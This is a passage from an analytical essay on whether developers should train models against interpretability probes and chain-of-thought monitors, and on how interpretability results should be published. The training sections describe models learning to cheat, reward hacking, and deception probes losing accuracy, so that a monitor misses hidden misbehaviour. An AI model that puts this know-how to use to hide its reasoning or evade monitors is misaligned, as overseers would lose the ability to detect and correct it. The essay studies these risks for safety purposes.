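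This is evidence against the view that training on a probe always makes it useless, but it comes from only one model and 360 training steps. Gemma could also easily earn the reward by answering correctly where it could and admitting ignorance elsewhere, so training put little pressure on it to hide the property being probed. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point" on whether interpretability can be used in training and still be useful for evaluation. Prasad and colleagues add that further optimisation might change the result.

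### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts will produce partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned this into a rule. Developers may train on an AI's output, but never on the method that produced it or the technique used to examine that method, because they need the technique to tell when the model is misbehaving. Mowshowitz was writing about research on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The researchers advised against putting strong training pressure on that reasoning in the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since recommended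 that developers, all else being equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

Models can learn to evade a monitor that developers train them against. People in the 2026 dispute mostly accept this but disagree about how often it happens and whether developers can prevent it.

A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post, offered a way to compare training on a tool with only testing with it. A company that only tests will discard each model the tool catches and start again until one passes. If each new model has probability *c* of having a flaw the tool catches and probability *u* of having one it misses, the model the company accepts is flawed with probability *u*/(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.1, that is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

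Now let the company train on the tool. This repairs some of the models it would have caught, but in a fraction *h* of them it only hides the flaw. The accepted model is then flawed with probability *u* + *hc*. Training on the tool is better only if

*u* + *hc* < *u*/(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *h* < *u*/(1 − *c*).

In this example, the repair may hide at most one flaw in seven. If the tool missed 1% of models instead of 10%, the limit would be about one in seventy. The better a tool works as a check, the more reliable the repair has to be to justify giving it up.

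The calculation assumes that the company has the resources to start again and has no second tool. It also treats each model as entirely sound or entirely flawed. The poster objected to this last assumption because a real model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly, and training changes how often it does each.

### The case for doing the research

Two days after McGrath's essay appeared, Nanda defended this line of work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that the method might help safety a great deal, but that nobody yet knows whether it would, so it would be a mistake not to find out. He did not argue that developers should already train their best models this way.

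Some goals are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour. For example, a developer might want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not because it has noticed that someone is watching, but two models can give identical answers for different reasons. Nanda also asks critics to be consistent. All training pushes a model towards some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to accept proxies based on outputs while forbidding those based on internals.

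Nanda expects the methods to work best when they steer a model between two lessons that fit the data about equally well. For example, training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model behave badly in general, though it could fit the same data by misbehaving only in the narrow case. An intervention that discourages the general lesson doesn't have to be very robust, because the model has another way to do well in training. It does have to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it. Nanda was involved in earlier work that removed unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, and he says the results somewhat supported this view.

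Critics answered that this misses the point of a held-out check. One commenter argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internals, but one who trains on the internals and then sees no more bad behaviour has nothing left to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, and that one may still work when another fails. He also questioned how much there was to lose, since in February 2026 he knew of no lie detector that he trusted and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability before releases as experimental.

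The same commenter thought the burden of proof would wrongly fall on people who object to a method. Companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it causes harm, and nobody makes them show that it is safe. If training against a detector seemed to solve reward hacking, they would use it even without a held-out detector they trusted. Nanda thought outsiders could easily run experiments that would reveal the harm, but he conceded that this might not be enough, since people would also have to show that the damaged tool had mattered. That concession strengthens the commenter's argument, because it is hard to show that an immature tool matters, even if it would have become valuable later.

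Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion. Critics also suspected that the company could justify that valuation only by helping the leading companies train their models. Nanda doubted this because there are perhaps five such customers, and any of them could rediscover the methods for less than Goodfire would charge. He thought companies that fine-tune open models were likelier buyers, and Goodfire had told him that selling to the leading developers was not its main plan. By July, Goodfire had announced Silico, a platform for training models that costs business customers $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. This fits Nanda's guess fairly well. However, the talks with OpenAI that The Information reported in November show that a leading developer could also acquire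 the methods by buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

Nanda's other reassurance was that changing the leading companies' training systems would take a lot of work. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't just add the probe's output to the reward, he conceded that doing this would be only "fairly annoying". A commenter then estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. Researchers should not count on inconvenience to keep these methods out of large training runs.

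Nanda suspects that using interpretability purely to improve capabilities would damage auditing less than using it to make a model safe. If so, a researcher who asks only whether a project advances capabilities may approve the one that is more dangerous for oversight. For example, the norm against advancing capabilities would allow a project to remove deception, which could make lie detectors less reliable, but rule out a project to adapt a model's language to its users, which probably wouldn't affect them.

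### How the tool is connected to training

Later posts shifted the argument from whether to train on interpretability to how. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks four arrangements from most to least harmful to the interpretability tool. In the most harmful, the gradient passes through the probe, so training can directly find the small shift in the activations that would stop the probe from firing. The second uses the probe's score only as a reward, the third runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire did, and the fourth keeps what the probe reads separate from what the reward changes.

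The argument for the second arrangement is that a good probe is usually right. If a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 attempts and a probe catches 95% of the cheating without false alarms, training rewards 500 honest attempts and 25 dishonest ones. If training makes all of these more likely in the same proportion, the share of cheating will fall from 50% to just under 5% (25 of 525). But the probe misses all the cheating that remains, so testing the result with the same probe would find nothing, and the final test needs a different tool.

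The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out the fourth arrangement in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but he offers human compassion as a counterexample. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in the brain's learned picture of the world. Yet people do not generally stop believing in the suffering to feel better.

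Byrnes argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. The reward depends on beliefs but changes desires, while beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, so the reward doesn't push beliefs to become unreadable. He later added that if the system happens upon a bad plan that the reward doesn't penalise, it will learn to repeat that plan. He also notes that human compassion fails fairly often. Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. One respondent suggested sending the updates only to chosen parts of a network, but nobody knows whether suitable parts exist. His defence therefore gives little support to projects on today's models.

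In April, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favoured more openness to training on proxies for good behaviour, while accepting the trade-off that Yudkowsky described. In July, Rauno Arike reviewed the experiments in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, drawing heavily on *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. They proved that the usual reinforcement-learning methods never send gradients through the reward. A probe penalty therefore makes some answers rarer but does not directly teach a model to give the same answer with different activations, though it can still cause harm indirectly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that combining a strong penalty with a strong limit on how far the model may move from its original behaviour made training much more likely to produce an honest model. In all four models they studied, the honest versions solved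 as many tasks as models that had no incentive to cheat.

They also found that deception probes can stop working even when they are kept out of training. In one setting, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks through ordinary training, with no probe involved in the reward. Before training, general-purpose deception probes ranked a dishonest answer above an honest one about 99% of the time. Afterwards, they did so only 38% to 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A new probe that the researchers trained for that task still separated the answers perfectly. Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it still works, and developers need to test it on the finished model.

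### Training with some tools and testing with others

McGrath's answer to the second worry is that developers would train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools need to be fast because they run on every example, while a test runs once before release and can be slower. He suggests using sparse autoencoders and similar methods for training, and reserving slower tools for testing, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language) and AI agents with plenty of time to investigate. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a leading developer's training run.

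The plan works only if the two sets of tools fail for different reasons. If each misses a fifth of all flaws and their failures are independent, both will miss 4%. If they share blind spots, both will miss 20%, and the second set adds nothing. McGrath acknowledges this limit, since the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. According to Arike, tools may share blind spots from the start, or they may start out different and degrade together when someone trains on one of them. A team can measure shared blind spots before training, but it has to run an experiment to find out whether the tools degrade together.

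The testing tools must also be good enough to find something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried three on natural behaviours, and none helped. Their results came out after McGrath's essay and make his optimism about expressive tools and agents harder to share for now.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* recommends that, as a further safeguard, a company evaluate the version of a model from before any training that used interpretability, and keep that version as widely available as the new one. People can then at least compare the two if the later model behaves strangely. This doesn't replace a held-out check, because the old version cannot show what the later training added.

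A commenter on the March post suggested using the tool to find and fix problems in the training setup. If a measure of reward hacking starts to rise, the developer stops training, fixes the tasks that allowed the cheating, and resumes from a checkpoint before the rise. The measure never enters the reward, so the model isn't trained to evade it. A model could still pass by luck, but this approach puts much less optimization pressure on the tool.

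Companies can also spoil a check by accidentally training against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward while training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. A company that plans to keep certain tools out of training therefore needs someone to verify that it has done so.

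### Questions to answer before starting

A researcher who is considering such a project should be able to answer these questions in writing.

- Would better data, a changed prompt or an ordinary reward do the job? If so, there is no reason to put the check at risk.
- What will the method make cheaper or better, apart from the behaviour it is meant to fix? The before-and-after test and the question about likely users apply here as they do to any other project.
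- What property will the team train on? Losing a probe for false dates costs little, but losing one for deception could leave nobody able to tell whether the model is safe.
- Does the model have an easy and honest way to earn the reward? If it does not, the pressure falls on the tool.
- How does the tool's reading reach the weights? Letting gradients pass through a probe is the riskiest choice. Nanda also warns against retraining a probe repeatedly during the run, because this may eventually produce a model that no probe of that kind can read.
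- Which tools will stay out of training, and who will verify that? The team should record how well they detect known flaws beforehand and repeat the test on the finished model, with newly trained probes as well as the old ones.
- What result would make the team stop? It should decide this before it sees a better-behaved model, and keep a copy from before the training to return to.

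## Deciding what to publish and to whom

A team can follow the norm when it chooses a project and still get a result that would help capability researchers, and it then has to decide who should see it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan treat this as a choice among audiences, such as five colleagues, the readers of a forum or the whole field of machine learning.

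### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, which means releasing low-risk work widely and high-risk work first, or only, to a trusted few. They list four steps, in order of effort and number of readers:

1. Send a private document to a small circle of people who will keep it confidential.
2. Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, discussion sites where an unusually large share of readers care about AI safety.
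3. Put a paper on the preprint server arXiv, which academics treat as the minimum for research to count.
4. Submit the paper to a major conference, where most readers care more about capabilities.

A researcher who chooses a forum for its small readership may still reach a large audience. Nanda's work on modular addition spread among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

The case for sharing a result with a small group first is that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a few researchers working on similar topics. Sharing it more widely mainly adds readers who want it for other purposes, along with benefits such as citations, recruits and credibility with funders. For a risky result, sharing with the small group may therefore provide much of the safety benefit with little of the risk. Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers to be cautious by default, because nobody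 can unpublish a finding, and to ask someone more senior when unsure.

The form of a result matters as well as its topic. Hobbhahn and Chan think a solution to superposition would be less likely to advance capabilities as a sparse coding scheme than as a fundamental insight that let people decode features everywhere in a transformer. A team can also withhold part of a paper. The imaginary team whose tool read a model's provisional answers could have released the tool without the remark about redundant layers, though users might soon have noticed the redundancy themselves.

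A few findings probably have most of the effect, so a review process should be judged by how it handles those few. Suppose a group produces 100 findings. If published, 98 of them would each bring dangerous systems forward by 0.1 months with no benefit to safety, and the other two would each bring them forward by 10 months. Those two account for 20 of the 29.8 months, or about two-thirds. If only those two are worth withholding, a reviewer who approves everything will be right about 98 of the findings and still allow all of the serious harm.

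The few papers that matter most are hard to spot, as the work on induction heads shows. Hobbhahn and Chan consider it very low risk to publish a paper that reports another circuit, and an induction head is part of a circuit. But the designers of H3 found the induction heads paper useful because of its broader claim that such heads account for most in-context learning. A reviewer who judged the paper by its type of research could easily have missed the importance of that claim.

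### Closing research, or choosing different research

Soares prefers research closure, which means sharing results freely within a committed group but not outside it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he describes a network across organisations whose members promise not to use what they learn to advance the most capable systems. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that, if he could coordinate everyone, this commitment would last until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. Closure would restrict what readers do with a result, while differential publishing restricts only who reads it at first. This matters if some trusted readers work for companies that build the most capable models.

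Bushnaq is more concerned with how researchers would collaborate once they had something to hide. He suggests that they start using confidentiality agreements based on honour rather than law, so that they don't lose time setting up arrangements later. The agreements would do little to restrain a stranger, but in a small field a researcher who broke one would lose the trust of most potential colleagues. A commenter on Soares's post proposed going further once researchers felt they were making real progress, with central lists of trusted people and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient and asked for ideas that would slow it less.

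Casper thinks researchers should often avoid projects that are too risky to publish. Such projects could be misused or copied even while they stay private, and the researchers could usually find something more robustly good to do. When people do take on risky work, he thinks they should have no financial stake in its success. Few researchers who own shares in the companies they work for, such as Anthropic or Goodfire, would meet that condition. He also thinks it is especially important to publish methods that make networks more interpretable but less capable.

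Nanda likewise cares more about which research people do than about whether they publish it, and he wants a field that values scientific understanding over improving a metric. He advises against doing research that would be harmful to publish, but the harm can become apparent only at the end, so he still wants people to think before they publish.

All four depend on judgement about individual results. They differ most in what they would do with a valuable discovery that already exists.

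### What organisations have done

The *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company, is the most detailed public example. It classified every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while members of named groups could know about a private one. Staff were to make a project secret by default if it could conceivably lead to capability progress.

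The procedure made secrecy easy to start and difficult to end. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Connor Leahy, the chief executive, had to justify a refusal. To move a project from secret to private, every member and Leahy had to agree. To then make it public, every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company had to agree. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including a senior manager, would lose their job.

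Conjecture's policy also barred staff from revealing that the company was using, or even interested in, a published method for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the method. Beyond five examples, the policy gave little guidance on recognising a dangerous idea and mostly left that judgement to project leaders and Leahy.

Conjecture explained the short lists of names with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The same arithmetic is a problem for Soares, who wants a community that is both large and closed. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of leaking a particular secret each year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. With a 0.1% chance each, it is about 61%. A large network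 could therefore probably delay the spread of a discovery, but could not reliably contain it for long.

Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules so that they could talk to each other more freely. Many supported the idea in conversation, but by Conjecture's account none had publicly committed to a similar policy. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing down, so its policy is now mainly useful as an example.

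Anthropic reviews potential publications case by case, according to Olah. Staff weigh the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and use a formal procedure for hazardous information in difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to detail what the company considers safe to publish. His account dates from March 2023 or earlier, when Anthropic was much smaller, so it is weak evidence of how the review works in 2026.

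In the same month, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company generally does not publish capabilities research, which includes work to make language models more efficient. The document classifies mechanistic interpretability separately, as "alignment science". An interpretability finding that also makes models more efficient would fit both categories, and the formal review presumably exists for such cases.

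Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether such a review could be impartial. One suspected that Anthropic's interpretability researchers felt pressure to produce work that excited their colleagues, many of whom work on capabilities. Another thought the team probably chose its own research directions, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture. A company that trains leading models can also still use a finding it keeps private. Soares's network would forbid this use, but Anthropic's commitment not to publish capabilities research does not.

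Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules for a different reason, to protect Google's competitive position. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. Whether an interpretability result counts as strategic probably depends on its commercial value, so the policy might happen to delay some results that advance capabilities, but it would not stop Google from using them.

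### What secrecy costs

Publication improves research partly because authors who expect strangers to read their work explain it better and check it more carefully. The two conflicting explanations of how small networks combine permutations both passed peer review, but later researchers could correct them because both were public. A mistake in a private document is less likely to be caught, especially if the readers are friends who share the author's assumptions.

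Shared tools also improve more slowly when few people use them. The commenter 1a3orn thinks people underestimate this drawback because they picture interpretability as a theory, when much of it is software. PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build neural networks, improved as thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation and added small options. A closed group would have to do all of that itself.

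Conjecture conceded that secrecy makes it harder to direct research and avoid duplicated work. It estimated in its policy document that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only for prompting other people's thinking, so hiding them wastes nearly all their value.

Not publishing is hardest on people outside established groups. Independent researchers get noticed by publishing, and academics need papers for their careers. Private circles usually leave out newcomers, who may not know the circles exist. One commenter with a paper almost ready to publish asked Hobbhahn and Chan for a link to "that google doc group", apparently thinking that anyone could join the private circle in their first step.

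James Payor favoured keeping most results within a single research group, but admitted he had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. He imagined a site where authors approve each reader and readers sign a promise not to use the work to advance capabilities, but could not picture it working. For recruitment, he preferred workshops with chosen participants to general publicity.

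Payor applied this view even to work he admired. He was glad to have read Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but expected that publishing it had been quite harmful. Another commenter answered that such work might bring a huge benefit by attracting many excellent researchers to interpretability. Payor replied that it also attracts people to capabilities research, citing Hyena. H3 and Hyena show that this does happen, but a comparison would also need to count the safety research that the same papers inspired, which nobody has done.

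Secrecy also keeps evidence from people who have to decide how to govern AI. A commenter pointed out that interpretability might settle disagreements about how hard alignment is without making it easier. If alignment turned out to be very hard, public evidence of this could help governments act. Evidence known only to a private network would be much less persuasive, since outsiders could not check it.

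*Secret Innovation*, a political science paper about public agencies, notes that small, secretive teams conceived satellites and the internet. In its model, secrecy can help risky projects survive their early stages, when managers in open institutions might refuse to approve them. This applies only partly to interpretability, where volunteers, students and small organisations can start projects without such approval.

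Some tests for deception should stay private even if interpretability research poses no capability risk. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that if researchers publish every such test, developers may train against them, which would make the tests unreliable as held-out checks.

### A tool that explains a whole network

In a useful hypothetical from the 2023 discussion, a researcher has a tool that explains every mechanism in a network, in terms that are easy to understand and to connect to specific parts of the network. The researcher must decide whether to publish the tool, keep it private, or share it with a limited group for a while.

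This tool scores highest for both safety benefit and capability risk under Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria, because auditors could use it to look for deception directly and engineers could use it to see which parts of a model were wasteful. Each rule would lead to a different decision about publishing it.

| Rule | Who would get the tool first | What would allow a wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Differential publishing | A few trusted people and organisations | A judgement that it helps alignment more than capabilities |
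| Soares's research closure | Everyone in the committed network | Humanity learning to use such knowledge wisely |
| Bushnaq's confidentiality agreements | Collaborators who have promised secrecy | He sets no condition |
| Casper's rule | Perhaps nobody, since the team might not have built it | It guides the choice of project, not the release of a finished tool |
| Nanda's view | Probably everyone | It is already the kind of understanding he wants the field to produce |
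| Conjecture's policy | People on a written list | Agreement of all members and most of the trusted outsiders |

Casper and Nanda both tell researchers to think first about which projects to do, but they disagree here. Casper might advise against a project if its success would produce something too dangerous to share. Nanda sees a tool that lets people understand a whole network as close to the purpose of the field. He worries mainly about results that help capability researchers without adding to understanding, and this tool would add more understanding than any other. He might still hesitate to release something this important, since he also wants researchers to consider direct effects on capabilities.

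Bushnaq and Soares would both keep the tool closed, but Bushnaq would probably start restricting publication earlier. He wants the agreements in place before anyone has a major insight, so the team would already have been working under them. Soares thinks the field can stay open while it is far from insights that would significantly improve capabilities. If the tool came from one sudden advance, his network might have to form after the most dangerous result had begun to spread.

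One commenter replied that the case was unclear but not very relevant, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up more of it, and a finished tool would leave little to speed up. This is a good answer about research, but it ignores how the tool would be used. Developers, auditors and governments would all want to run it on their own models, and most of its safety benefit may come from that.

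The holders could give others some of this benefit without giving them the tool. They could examine other organisations' models and report only dangerous behaviour, withholding any explanation of how to make the models cheaper. This would also make it harder for developers to train against the tool, but developers would have to trust the holders with their models' weights, and outsiders would find it hard to check the reports. This approach seems the best first step for a tool this powerful, provided several independent groups hold it and can check each other's findings. It would be a poor choice for an ordinary software library, whose users would lose more from the restrictions than anyone would gain.

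### Open releases in 2025 and 2026

The largest developers have publicly released substantial interpretability tools. In May 2025 Anthropic released a library that produces attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. The library works on several open-weight models, and anyone can explore the graphs on a public website. In the announcement, Anthropic said it released the tools because people's understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities, and it invited others to improve them. It did not discuss how capability researchers might use them.

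In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The announcement focused on safety uses, such as studying jailbreaks and hallucinations. The release came eight months after the press reports about delayed papers, so the stricter rules evidently did not prevent Google DeepMind from sharing interpretability tools on a large scale.

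AuditBench released its 56 models with hidden behaviours in 2026, along with its auditing agent. Under differential publishing, this release is easier to justify than the release of attribution graphs or autoencoders. The models were modified versions of one that was already public, and their main use is to test whether auditors can find the behaviours. Attribution graphs and autoencoders are more general, so developers could also use them to diagnose weaknesses in a model's performance.

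These releases are closer to what 1a3orn wanted than to what Soares or Conjecture proposed. Releasing them openly was probably right, because they are far less powerful than the hypothetical tool and work on open models gives independent researchers something they could not afford to produce themselves. But the announcements alone don't show whether anyone weighed the capability risk beforehand, since a review of the kind Olah described would take place in private and, even if done carefully, might not change the announcement.

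Authors could make their reasoning easier to check by stating who reviewed a release and whether they withheld anything. Publishing a detailed list of possible capability uses would be riskier, because it could direct readers to the uses the authors were worried about. They could instead give that list to a reviewer outside the team and publish it once the uses were common knowledge.

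## Keeping the norm as the field grows

Private reviews and promises of confidentiality work best among people who know each other and share a motive. Interpretability researchers were once nearly such a group. By 2026 the field also included academics with no particular interest in AI risk, teams at the companies that build the leading models, and start-ups with investors to satisfy.

### One name for several communities

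Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, as Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in *Mechanistic?* (2024). He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which many researchers had begun to distrust. Many people from outside machine learning joined the community that formed around this work, often because they feared language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, its members mostly shared findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops.

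When this community turned from image models to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of neural networks since at least 2016. They had held their first dedicated workshop in 2018, and by 2020 their main conference had a track for the subject. Some of them complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old methods. But many adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability", because students wanted to work on it and charities linked to effective altruism were giving millions of dollars in grants for it.

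The term "mechanistic interpretability" has four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. It can refer to research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, any research the alignment-linked community produces, or all interpretability research. Bereska and Gavves worded the norm as a rule for the whole field, but the people who discussed it in 2023 belonged to one community within it. A linguist who probes how a model represents grammar may do the same kind of work without having met anyone who holds the norm.

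Saphra and Wiegreffe also consider what would happen if the alignment community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. Many researchers might leave, while others would stay because they are curious or believe people should understand the tools they use. The field would then keep its methods but lose many of the people most likely to worry about capability externalities.

By 2025, the field included researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. The review that Sharkey and colleagues published that year had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Leap Laboratories, from non-profits such as FAR AI, and from universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Company teams were already a large part of the field. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic,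 Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, most of them from Anthropic.

Private investment came later and was much larger than the early grants. In 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million in a single round, which it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The venture capital firm B Capital led the round, and other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

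### What alignment researchers said in 2024

The most direct evidence on whether researchers hold the norm comes from a survey by AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research. In spring 2024 it asked alignment researchers about their personalities, values and views of the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 responses, nearly all from people who had seen a post on LessWrong. Most respondents were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

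Two of the statements concerned capabilities:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents generally disagreed with both. When asked to predict how the whole community would answer, they wrongly expected it to see the two kinds of work as incompatible. They were much better at predicting that their peers favoured interpretability and evaluations over other research directions, so they were not simply unaware of their peers' views.

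More than 60% also supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, so enthusiasm for faster progress does not explain the disagreement with the statements. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capabilities were advancing too quickly for alignment research to add much. That may be right, but the wording is a simpler explanation, because almost any useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities. A person who refuses to aim at capability advances, or who weighs them against the safety benefit as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, would also reject the first statement. The survey is therefore good evidence that the strictest version of the norm lacks wide support, but weak evidence about milder versions. Two respondents also complained that these questions were unclear.

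If researchers believe their colleagues would disapprove of risky work, they may avoid it even when hardly anyone would object. This mistaken belief can sustain a norm for a while, but the norm is likely to weaken once researchers learn what their colleagues really think.

Readers questioned the sample in the comments on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account that also covers effective altruists. One had abandoned the survey because it was long and required answers to questions that seemed uninteresting. This reader expected busy, established researchers to do the same, especially since AE Studio was new to the field, leaving a sample that was junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI,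 Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research.

The reply shows that most respondents were not hobbyists, but not how senior they were, because an employer was listed if even one of its researchers responded. For each qualifying respondent, AE Studio gave $40 to a charity the respondent chose, and 63 of the 93 donations went to two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and MATS. This is weak evidence that respondents were junior, since people who had recently attended those programmes might well choose them, but the choice of charities was limited. The sample also covered alignment researchers in general, so it probably missed most academics who do interpretability for other reasons and have even less reason to hold the norm.

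A newer survey, CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026), does not fill the gap, because none of its 15 questions covered research that might advance capabilities. CaML, a non-profit interested in compassion in AI systems, polled a panel of 14 researchers and then the wider community, which cast 1,444 votes. Among community respondents, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, while the panel was close to evenly split. People who doubt the safety benefit of interpretability have less reason to accept a capability risk for its sake. But the poll ran on the EA Forum, so its respondents may differ greatly from the people who build the tools.

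### Status and mentoring

Nanda has put most weight on what the field admires. In his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he wrote that he judges work by how well it tracks the truth and what it teaches him about models, rather than by whether it improves them. Status can influence people who aren't bound by any rule, because nearly everyone wants their colleagues' respect. It also affects which projects people start, since they consider what would impress others when choosing.

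In 2023, status probably supported the norm within the alignment community. One commenter on the same post complained that LessWrong rewarded people too much for caution about capabilities. But status depends on who awards it, and interpretability researchers have since sought a larger audience at machine-learning conferences.

Nanda also hoped that the field would not make its goal "to make a number go up". His own team at Google DeepMind has since turned to proxy tasks, which produce numbers that people will try to raise. A 2026 forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers should be honest about whether they are trying to understand a model or improve a metric, since a tool can be useful without explaining anything. The team's change of direction doesn't have to defeat Nanda's hope, because a team can gain status by detecting more hidden misbehaviour without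 making any model more capable. But a team could also gain status by reporting better coding scores, so the hope now depends on which numbers the field admires.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability distinguished the field by its culture and "research taste" instead of a strict technical definition. Newcomers learn these from their mentors, who can pass on habits that nobody has written down. Training can also limit what newcomers know, because many tutorials began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which made earlier work easy to miss.

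MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has been a main route into the field since 2021. At least 719 people applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, according to a commenter on AE Studio's post. A few dozen mentors can therefore influence a large share of the next generation, and they will pass on their own versions of the norm. Nanda tells beginners to worry less, and one junior researcher thanked him for it in the comments. Hobbhahn and Chan tell beginners not to worry much about a first project, and to ask someone more senior if they see real cause for concern.

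That advice works only if the senior person has thought about the question and the beginner thinks to ask it. A mentor could make this more reliable by asking every student, before publication, who else might use the result and for what. This would take a few minutes and teach students to ask the question on their own.

### Reviewers and funders

The move to conferences gave reviewers some influence over work that had once gone straight onto forums. They could require an impact statement that covers capability externalities, with questions drawn from Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire. But reviewers see a paper after the research is finished, and often after the authors have posted it online. They can improve its account of the risks but usually cannot stop anyone from using the finding.

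Authors also have little reason to be frank, because an impact statement that names a serious risk may count against the paper. In 2026, some alignment researchers who feared that censors could use their field's methods urged colleagues to take impact statements seriously, which suggests that many authors had not. A statement is more useful to researchers if they write it at the start of the project, while they can still change course.

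Funders can act at that stage because they choose among projects before the work is done. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did so in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post about the programme, quotes its condition that a proposal was "not in scope" if it would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This condition closely resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's question about whether a project improves safety only by improving something else. Under it, a researcher could not get a grant by presenting a more accurate classifier as a safety improvement.

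The condition is weaker than the norm. It excludes a project whose safety benefit comes *primarily* from better general performance, but allows one that improves safety directly and also makes training cheaper. In its description of the programme, NSF invited both methods for interpreting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour and methods for adapting that logic to improve performance. The latter could produce capability advances.

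The programme was also small and short. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and is now archived. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety work, recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, including one to Harvard researchers for mathematical assurances that generative AI will behave as intended.

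Even so, the condition is a good model for other funders, because reviewers can apply it to a written proposal without guessing at the applicant's motives. Interpretability funders could also require grantees to measure a model's capability before and after any change to it. But they could not influence people who don't need their money. Goodfire, for example, raised 7.5 times the programme's total of $20 million in a single round.

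### Whether a safety team can have its own aims

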